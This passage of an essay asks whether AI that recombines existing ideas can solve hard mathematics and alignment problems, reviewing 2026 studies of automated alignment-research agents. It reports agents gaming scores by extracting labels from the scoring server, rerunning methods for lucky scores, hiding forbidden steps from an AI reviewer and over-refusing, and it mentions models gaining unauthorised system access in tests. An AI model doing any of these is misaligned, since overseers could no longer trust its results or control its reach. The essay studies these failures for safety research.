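Mathematicians were clearly wrong about the route to a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. With unit distances, they were wrong about whether the conjecture was true, which is a separate mistake. For the full Riemann hypothesis, Williams quotes Tao's remark from March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. A new connection is a recombination, so Tao may well turn out to be right. In at least one case, experts did know a route that worked. The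 Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous question was whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI answered yes in September, and Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved a stronger version in November, with heavy use of AI. Tao says the stronger proof followed one of the expected routes, which was to find an approximate solution numerically and then show rigorously that an exact one lies nearby.

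Still, one clear misjudgment on a problem this important makes the experts' sense that a concept is missing look unreliable. Experts who have failed at a problem for decades know that the combinations people have *tried* don't work, but they know much less about the rest. A hundred techniques can form 161,700 sets of three, and hardly anyone has mastered even a small share of the techniques. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, describes two areas, hyperbolic three-manifolds and arithmetic, that are much more closely connected than they appear, and says it is hard for one person to be an expert on both, let alone to pursue a wild idea that joins them. A specialist may therefore not be able to tell whether a problem needs a new concept or a known technique from another field. A model trained on the literature of every field has an advantage in finding such techniques.

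This doesn't show that existing concepts are enough for every problem. AI presumably solves the problems for which they are enough first, and we hear much less about the others. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out in *Mathematics of the Future* that a list of successes leaves out how many attempts failed and how much computing or human guidance each success took. One of the few published success rates is 2.5%, from a DeepMind agent that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in May 2026. Calegari calls the October papers a watershed but says they made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program. Some of the unsolved problems may need a new concept, and others just a better model.

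### Solving problems and building theories

A more serious objection is that somebody had already written down every one of these problems. The AI had a precise statement to work from and a way to tell with certainty whether it had succeeded, but much of what mathematicians do comes with neither.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives the example of a theorem he considers his second-best result, which was easy to state and prove. The proof took a few pages once he had redone a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later became the key to his solution of a well-known conjecture.

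Formally, Bessis's step is a small edit to existing axioms, much like the edit to Euclid's parallel postulate. A system that recombines existing knowledge could easily have written it down. But nobody had posed the theorem, so no proof-checker could have rewarded a system for progress towards it. This sort of work requires a sense of which edits are worth pursuing for hundreds of pages, and the successes of 2026 provide little evidence about whether AI has that sense.

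In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny that AI has "solved" mathematics. They argue that a machine-checked proof that nobody understands gives certainty without the ideas that mathematicians wanted, and that mathematics also involves developing concepts, building theories and asking new questions. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, similarly distinguishes progress as a checklist of famous problems from progress as something open-ended.

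The first of these grounds matters a great deal to mathematicians and less to the argument about recombination. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), compares the Riemann proof to a book that Alpöge took off a shelf and that everyone can now try to read. If this is a complaint, it is about what people have understood so far, and it doesn't make the proof any less of a discovery.

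The second ground is stronger, but the line between solving problems and building theories is blurry. A proof of millions of lines needs a huge number of intermediate statements that nobody had posed. Rubinstein's check of the original Lean proof covered 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations. Many came from existing libraries or are trivial, but plenty must have been new, and producing the proof required choosing which new statements were worth making. This is easier than Bessis's kind of work because the target is fixed, so an intermediate result is worth having if it helps to reach the final theorem. Arthur and Polak's circuit-building program also did well when it had a list of goals, and stalled when they removed one.

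It is also not clear that AI has tried to build theories and failed. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that companies went after Erdős problems because a single public list of them could serve as a benchmark. There is no similar benchmark for good definitions. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, complains of an "excessive emphasis" on solving open problems automatically. Etingof and Gerovitch expect that people will still be needed to formulate questions and decide which matter, but they allow that AI may eventually do this better too.

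The closest match to these results in alignment is formal research. A proof that a model meets some definition of safety would be useful even if nobody could read it, as long as people understood the statement it proved. Choosing the definition, though, resembles Bessis's work.

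## What has AI done so far when given alignment research to do?

In 2026, teams of AI agents beat human baselines on alignment problems where a program could score every attempt, mostly by combining published methods and testing many variants. The best evidence comes from two studies by Anthropic and researchers in its fellows programme, in which the agents were told to raise a numerical score. The score provides an automatic check on each attempt, like a proof-checker in mathematics, although a benchmark score is much easier to game than a proof.

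### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using judgements that are often wrong. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) sets up a small version of this problem, in which a language model with 0.5 billion weights stands in for the people and one with 4 billion weights for the more capable AI. For each pair of chatbot replies, the weak model labels the one it predicts people preferred, and it makes many mistakes. The task is to train the strong model, without access to the correct labels, to predict people's preferences better than the weak model does.

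The score is the **performance gap recovered** (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the trained model} - \text{accuracy of the weak teacher}}{\text{accuracy after training on correct labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% then has a PGR of 0.75.

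Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem as automated alignment researchers (AARs). Each had its own workspace for running experiments, and they shared findings and code with each other, using a forum for the findings. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about \$18,000.

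The agents worked more hours than two people could in a week, and they were free to invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them partly fit their methods to the test. These advantages make 0.97 an overestimate, but they probably don't explain most of a gap this large, because the best method also worked on data the agents had not been optimising for.

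### What the agents came up with

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, and a few as "alien". Their example of an alien idea, which reached a PGR of 0.75, trains the strong model on only half of the examples. It chooses them using four signals:

- whether a simple classifier can predict the weak teacher's label from the strong model's internal representation of the example
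- whether similar examples have the same label
- how many similar examples there are
- whether the weak teacher was moderately confident, as opposed to nearly certain or nearly guessing

Each of these uses a textbook tool, and an expert could explain the whole method in a few sentences. The method is therefore a recombination, though apparently not one the team would have thought of. The agents also succeeded in several directions the team had expected to fail.

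When the agents chose their own directions, they soon settled on the same few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human baseline, but they did much better when each began with a different hint, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. The hints were deliberately vague, so the human contribution was small but useful.

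More detailed guidance made things worse. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Si and colleagues similarly found that AI proposals lost much of their appeal once people carried them out. An agent that can run a small test first and drop an idea after a bad result doesn't need to be good at judging proposals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that having many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste.

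### Where the methods stopped working

The team tried two of the agents' methods on maths and coding tasks, where the strong model had to judge whether an answer was correct. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, and those were much less accurate for code.

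In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would do. The method also depends on the model's own judgements, and they tried only one simple way of getting these. Still, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

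The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each question, because that answer was usually right. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents could also extract correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The team disqualified such entries but had not predicted these tricks.

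### Ten alignment failures

The second study is closer to the routine work of making a model behave well. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models. The title of the later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is more cautious. The agents worked like this:

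1. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for each method they found.
2. Five AARs, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. An AI monitor read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, or training answers from Claude or any larger model.
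4. The method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The score and code went to a shared forum, and the AAR began again. This continued for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

Without the rule against using answers from larger models, an agent could simply have trained the small model to copy Claude.

On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closes. They call this share "headroom closed" and combine it across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark gets zero overall, even if it improves on all the others.

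| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a misleading wrapper | 67% |
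| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

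Chen and colleagues also tested for each failure with a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks. They then used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations likely to provoke the bad behaviour and another scores the response. The trained models were safer in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These tests are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did not just get a high score by luck.

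The models lost some general ability. Accuracy at following precise instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. These drops passed the study's capability check because it could reliably detect only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The study team then carried out the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

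The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On jailbreaks, it closed 67% of the headroom, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. On three failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

The zeros are partly due to the rules. The researchers submitted a plan and never saw a result, so they could not fix a method that improved two benchmarks and slightly worsened a third. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, many of them revisions of earlier ones. The comparison shows that AI trial and error beats untested proposals from experienced people, but it is little evidence of whose ideas are better. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

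An AAR was also cheap to run, at about \$4 an hour compared with \$150 for a researcher. Five AARs working for 6.4 hours would cost about \$130, not counting the graphics processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time would cost \$1,200.

Starting the AARs from human ideas didn't help either. In 30 runs, the AARs received one of the researchers' ideas, with instructions to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. They did about as well as AARs that chose their own direction in 30 other runs. For jailbreaks, the team also gave each of five AARs a different human idea. This made their methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

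Every run began with a survey of published research, so even the unguided agents started from human ideas. The experiment tested whether one more human idea helps an agent that has read the literature, and on these problems it did not. The results therefore do not show that the agents could do without human ideas.

### How much of it was recombination?

Judging by the 1,601 methods that the agents wrote up, nearly all of their work recombined existing knowledge. For each type of alignment failure, they mostly converged on the approach that dominates the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

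The best agent method for deception, for example, has the same core as the best human idea: it trains the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked neutrally. The agent added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, such as a document that names either Sydney or Canberra as the capital of Australia. The model has to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it can't succeed by contradicting everything it reads. Matched pairs are a standard experimental control, and more than half of the agents' methods used them in some form.

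Chen and colleagues had three Claude models rate how surprising each idea was on a scale of 1 to 100. A score of 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, 41 to 60 a less obvious adaptation of known parts, and 81 to 100 a new mechanism. The human ideas averaged 42, typical AAR ideas 33, and the AARs' winning methods 36. Model judges are unreliable on novelty, so these small differences mean little. But all three averages are well within the range for recombination (21 to 60), and the AARs' winning methods were, if anything, more obvious than the human ideas.

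One experiment gives weak evidence of how much the agents depended on the literature. Without internet access, the sycophancy team closed 29.4% of the headroom with a literature survey and 20.7% without one, but these were single runs, and repeated runs differed from each other by more than this gap. The full set-up, with both the survey and internet access, closed only 23.3%, which taken at face value would mean that internet access made the agents worse.

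### Taking away a building block

Another experiment is more directly relevant to the sceptics' argument because it shows what happens to a search when a useful technique is missing. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search several times, limiting which training techniques the agents could use.

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example answers, from public datasets only | 6.0% |
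| Ordinary training on example answers, with any data they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains a model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, such as those the copy gives when no user is pressing it to agree. Adding this technique quadrupled the result. The agents with ordinary training and free choice of data tried more methods than any other team but finished last.

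In the unrestricted run, the winning method added another known technique, activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The agents used it to make the frozen copy less sycophantic, then trained the model to match that copy. This method clearly recombines existing techniques, and it worked better than anything the restricted teams found.

The result gives the sceptics some support. Jones's growth model assumes that recipes with a new ingredient are no better on average than the rest. In this experiment they were much better, and more searching did not make up for the lack of self-distillation. But self-distillation was already in the literature, and the agents adopted it almost immediately when the rules allowed it. The experiment covers one failure and one small model, with a single run for each restriction.

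### Asking for novelty

An agent that prefers obvious methods may have no reason to try others, so Chen and colleagues reran two searches and allowed only methods that a judge rated above 60 for surprise. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas for these failures scored 36 and 41.

The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. The share of headroom closed rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In the audits, the novel method was far safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. The agents can produce less obvious ideas on request, but two runs are too few to show whether this is worthwhile. Even the more novel methods received novelty scores in a band that the judges' instructions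 describe as unexpected combinations or new components made from known ingredients.

Variety among the ideas did not seem to matter much in this study. As the searches went on, the methods became slightly less varied while the scores kept rising. This is weak evidence, since agents that have found something good would stop looking elsewhere. It also seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that different starting points helped a great deal. This may be because the failures in the August study already had well-known remedies, so converging on the dominant approach did little harm. Training a strong model with a weak teacher had no such remedy, and agents that all chose self-training missed better methods.

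### Lucky scores, narrow tests and cheating

The highest of about 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good, and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method would still score about 8 points above average.

The audits suggest that the later part of the search added little real safety. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the search had stopped improving safety or was still improving it slowly.

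Using several benchmarks mattered a lot. Three teams worked on jailbreaks with only one benchmark each. Each team raised its score on that benchmark, but the winning methods brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks the teams had not used. Some of the largest gains also came from models that refused harmless requests.

The same shortcut appeared when twelve AARs spent a week searching for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. One method scored 48%, but it made the model too ready to refuse, and the researchers had anticipated this and written a rule that excluded it. The best acceptable method scored 21.6%. Without the rule, the search would have produced a less helpful model with a higher safety score.

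Monitoring after the runs flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, for cheating. In most of the 39, the agents reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they copied the format of a benchmark into the training data, or disguised a forbidden step in the description that the AI reviewer would read. None of these attempts became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

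### Aligning a slightly more capable model

Most of this work used a strong AI to improve much weaker models, but in practice developers would want AI to help align its successor. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, which is slightly more capable on a general index. The early version had been trained on some alignment data but had not gone through most of the training Anthropic does before release.

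In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, while published training pipelines for open models use hundreds of thousands or more.

This is impressive, but narrower than it sounds. Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same audit that produced the 65%, so that figure is biased upward, as the best of many attempts usually is. The audit covered only ten known failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. Sonnet 5 was allowed to create only data, not new training methods, so the experiment shows how far existing methods can go but not whether Sonnet 5 would have invented anything new.

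### Experiments in interpretability

Agents have begun to do some interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that Claude, left to improve sparse autoencoders on an artificial benchmark, raised the accuracy score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional human suggestions, the score reached 0.97, higher than the author had believed possible.

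Part of the gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, an older technique for breaking signals into simple parts. Claude found the paper and turned the algorithm, which the post's author had never heard of, into a component of the autoencoder. As with the unit distance counterexample, the technique was already known in a neighbouring field. A commenter on the post expected that much automated research would amount to an elaborate search over settings, but thought this might be good enough if it was cheap and sometimes found something useful. The gains may not carry over from artificial data to real language models.

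*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a similar process in which two coding agents repeatedly redesigned statistical models that predict a number from a table of data, trying to make them both accurate and easy to interpret. Across 65 datasets, the agents found new types of model that balanced the two goals better than many existing ones. But the interpretability score measured whether a language model could work out how each model behaves, so the new models may not be easy for a person to interpret.

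Explaining a language model's inner workings is harder to score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an agent that designs its own experiments on circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Its explanations are open-ended and can vary a lot between runs, and often nobody knows the right answer. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on one part of this work, finding the internal features of a model that correspond to a given concept. It scores their choices against reference choices from experts. Hard-to-check work generally has no such reference, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that an agent's mistakes could then go unnoticed.

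Agents also seem to need people more to create a benchmark than to score well on one. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents building benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. Human ideas did not help the AARs, but the AARs had a different task. In the August study, people had already decided which failures mattered and checked by hand that each benchmark measured the right behaviour, so the agents only had to find a training method that raised the score. Someone who creates a benchmark has to decide what is worth measuring, without a score to show whether they have chosen well.

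## Which alignment problems might recombination fail to solve?

In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents did well on alignment problems that people had already found a way to score. Some alignment researchers think nobody can score the hardest problems yet, because the field lacks the concepts to say what a solution would look like. If so, a system that only recombines existing ideas could top every alignment benchmark without getting closer to solving the hardest problems.

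### Problems that nobody can state precisely

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is largely an attempt to supply missing concepts. Researchers ask, for example, what it means for a system to have a goal, or when one agent can justifiably trust another. In March 2026 a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* quoted a description of the field's aims. According to the description, researchers want clear philosophical accounts and mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency, optimisation and abstraction, as "building blocks" for plans to align very powerful AI. They hope to learn from these which kinds of safety are impossible, and eventually to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves.

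Critics object that this work makes no testable predictions about existing AI. Some researchers doing it reply that they want a theory that makes such predictions but don't have one yet.

Interpretability has a similar problem, even though it is much more experimental. Researchers talk about the circuits in a network but have no agreed way to tell where one circuit ends and the next begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) tries to explain how circuits compete and survive during training. It finds that the predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit, and that the obvious definitions don't seem consistent. It concludes that defining a circuit, which had looked like a detail, is the real problem. In Kuhn's terms, parts of alignment may lack a paradigm within which AI could do normal science.

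Concepts that work for today's AI may also stop working for more capable AI. Developers currently look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. John Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), imagines a more capable AI whose written reasoning is so long that it resembles the records of an entire simulated society. Nobody could read much of it. Some members of the society would probably discuss deception even if the whole system was aligned, and their discussions might have little to do with what the system eventually did. Wentworth compares this to a charity that constantly talks about reducing poverty but has quite different effects.

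To monitor such a system, people would need some idea of what it means for the whole society to intend something. That idea could be new, or it could be borrowed from economists and political scientists, who have long studied how the behaviour of organisations differs from what their members say. Researchers can also start small, since the nine copies of Claude that shared a forum in Wen and colleagues' study were already a simple society of this sort.

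### What theorists get from language models

Some of the most direct evidence for the sceptics comes from people who have tried to use language models for theoretical alignment work. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski compared asking models for code with asking them for help with mathematical philosophy. If the code was wrong, Demski could keep pointing out problems until it worked. On technical alignment questions, the models mostly agreed with and summarised whatever Demski said, and their attempts at structured reasoning were usually wrong.

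Demski found this puzzling because both tasks involve translating ordinary language into a formal one. Mathematical philosophy may be harder, and it is much rarer in the training data, but Demski doubted that either reason was the whole explanation. The essay doesn't claim that models can't do this work. It proposes that engineers and safety researchers work together to make models better at it, with experts giving detailed corrections.

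Two years later, a researcher in the LessWrong discussion described models as "Google Search Plus Plus". The researcher said they were good at finding relevant known facts and occasionally combined several into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, they were almost always useless, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. When someone asked whether the newer models Claude Fable and Sol were different, the researcher said they had improved at what earlier models already did fairly well, and that it was too early to say more.

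This is close to what a sceptic would predict, but it comes from the informal experience of a few people, and the models have improved a great deal since. AI's recent proofs in mathematics were conceptually complex, but they started from precise statements, whereas much of the work in agent foundations is finding such statements.

### Answers that only look right

An AI that couldn't help with a problem, and admitted it, would waste some time but do little harm. Wentworth is more worried about "slop", which is AI output that looks fine at first glance but is wrong or empty. In his view, this is how things are most likely to go badly:

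1. A company builds AI that greatly speeds up research, and asks it how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
2. The AI produces a plausible proposal that would not work.
3. Nobody can safely test the proposal on a superintelligence, and the company's alignment team has experience only with much weaker systems.
4. The team accepts the proposal and the company goes ahead. If anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late.

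None of this requires the AI to have bad intentions. Asking it to criticise its own proposal may not help, because arguments that satisfy a particular group of researchers are easier to find than a real solution, so a search will find them first.

Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is sound, that every sound proposal convinces the reviewers, and that 2% of unsound ones do too. About 5% of the convincing proposals are sound. If the AI becomes more persuasive, so that 10% of unsound proposals convince the reviewers, that share falls to 1%. Generating more proposals doesn't change either share. Real reviewers may also be less discerning than those in this example, since the experts in Baig and colleagues' study at first barely agreed on which proposals were better.

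One objection is that an AI whose alignment ideas only sound good should also have ideas for improving AI that only sound good, so it would never lead to superintelligence. The usual reply is that companies can quickly test whether a change makes a model more capable and discard the changes that don't, but they can't test a method for aligning a system that doesn't exist yet. This reply seems right to me for short-term improvements, but it limits the argument to alignment ideas that people can't test on current models, since they can filter the testable ones in the same way.

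The slop argument applies to inventive AIs as well as recombining ones, since both could produce convincing mistakes. A recombining AI would be safe to use wherever people could check its work. But if a field lacks the right concepts, its reviewers would have trouble noticing that a proposal lacks them too.

### Finding out what a model knows

**Eliciting latent knowledge** means finding information that is present in a model's internal activity but does not appear in its output. This problem is a good test case for the missing-concepts argument because researchers have tried many known tools on it.

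Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem in 2021 with a story about a vault. An AI guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would then look fine, even if the AI's internal activity represented the theft. The owner therefore wants to train a "reporter", an add-on that reads the internal activity and reports whether the diamond is still there.

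The obvious method, rewarding the reporter for correct answers in cases where people know the answer, doesn't ensure honesty, because two very different reporters would get perfect marks. One reports what the AI's internal activity implies about the diamond, and the other reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They agree whenever people can label the case correctly, and they differ when the camera has fooled everyone, which is when the owner most needs the truth. The training data fits both reporters, just as Ord's measurements along a single line fitted several different surfaces. Preferring simpler reporters might select the honest one, but it could easily be the more complicated one if the AI represents the world very differently from people.

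The simplest tool researchers have tried is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes need a well-defined concept to look for, and that they find correlations, so the variables they pick out may not be the ones that cause the model's behaviour. A probe trained on human labels also has the same problem as the reporter.

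In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by using logic. Their probe reads the activations for a question with the answer "yes" attached, and again with "no" attached, and gives each version a probability of being true. Training minimises

$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from answering 50% every time. However, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that arbitrary features, not just truth, can fit this pattern. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the questions, the probe often picked up that opinion instead of the right answer.

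Other researchers intervene in the network directly. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to internal features for detecting harm and for refusing, which together turned the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model still had what it needed to answer correctly. The results are preliminary, and the researchers could confirm them only because they knew the answers.

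Newer tools are designed to read the activations. One of them, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate version of the lens to each group, borrowing a refinement from another lens and filtering out spurious words. The improved lens shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. This recombination succeeded, but a list of active concepts does not show what the model believes about them. For example, the word "diamond" could appear on the list whether or not the diamond was there.

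*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in whole sentences. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One turns an activation into a description in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. All of these parts already existed, and combining them produced a useful method. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods.

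Yet the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If the first copy consistently wrote "present" for "missing", and the second consistently reversed the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good. Starting from copies of an ordinary language model presumably makes such a code unlikely, but the score alone can't rule it out.

### Does this show that a concept is missing?

Each of these tools can uncover something that a model does not say, but none of them solves the vault problem. To trust that a readout reflects the model's own knowledge, rather than a correlate or somebody else's opinion, researchers must already know the answer or confirm it some other way. A precise definition of what a model knows, in a form that training could aim for, would fill this gap, so researchers seem to be missing a concept.

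There are at least two other explanations. People may not have tried enough combinations. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a review of AI safety research in 2025, lists only nine papers on extracting latent knowledge, compared with 33 on reverse-engineering networks. Or the original problem may have no general solution, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, however strangely an AI represented the world.

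Researchers can make some progress without settling this by testing their tools on models with planted secrets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a deliberately misaligned model, and AI agents that could read the descriptions investigated it better than agents using other methods. This is encouraging, but a planted secret may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, so success on such tests isn't enough to show that the tools would find the second kind.

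### Three reasons for doubt

Conceptual thinking is part of ordinary science, and AI companies already train models to do science. Goel and colleagues, for example, had to distinguish a model that gets the answer wrong from one that represents the right answer and withholds it, and then work out what evidence would separate the two. Any good experiment involves some of this thinking, so a model practices it by learning to run good experiments. But the model gets feedback on its thinking only when an experiment eventually shows whether it was right. It is unknown whether the skill carries over to questions that no experiment can settle, though the theorists' experience suggests that it had not carried over very far by early 2026.

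Much of safety may also depend on applying known methods well. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. In three of them, a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, which can be fixed without any new concept. Anthropic also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in earlier reports on its models, so recognising them was evidently not enough to solve them.

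Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that people's view of Anthropic depends on whether safety mainly requires operational excellence and caring about the outcome. He considers the goal achievable for Anthropic if so, but thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. The experiments on ten alignment failures support the more optimistic view for misbehaviour that people can already measure, but they provide little evidence about superintelligence.

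The third reason is that people can tell whether a problem needed a new concept only after it is solved. Mathematicians expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but it didn't. Alignment researchers have a much shorter track record, so their sense of which concepts are missing deserves no more trust than the mathematicians' did.

Researchers may also be wrong about the concepts they already have. For years, many interpretability researchers believed in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This belief led researchers to build tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread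 the evidence. In his view, most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and grew into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In preliminary checks of a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron directions have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, the field's problem was a misleading concept, and an AI that recombined the literature would have adopted the same concept. Claude's overnight work on sparse autoencoders would then have improved a tool that people needed less than they thought. But the replacement idea was also in the literature, in a forgotten part of a 2021 paper Cammarata had worked on. A system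 that reads everything could have found it, but would also have needed a reason to take it seriously.

### Replacing the problem with an easier one

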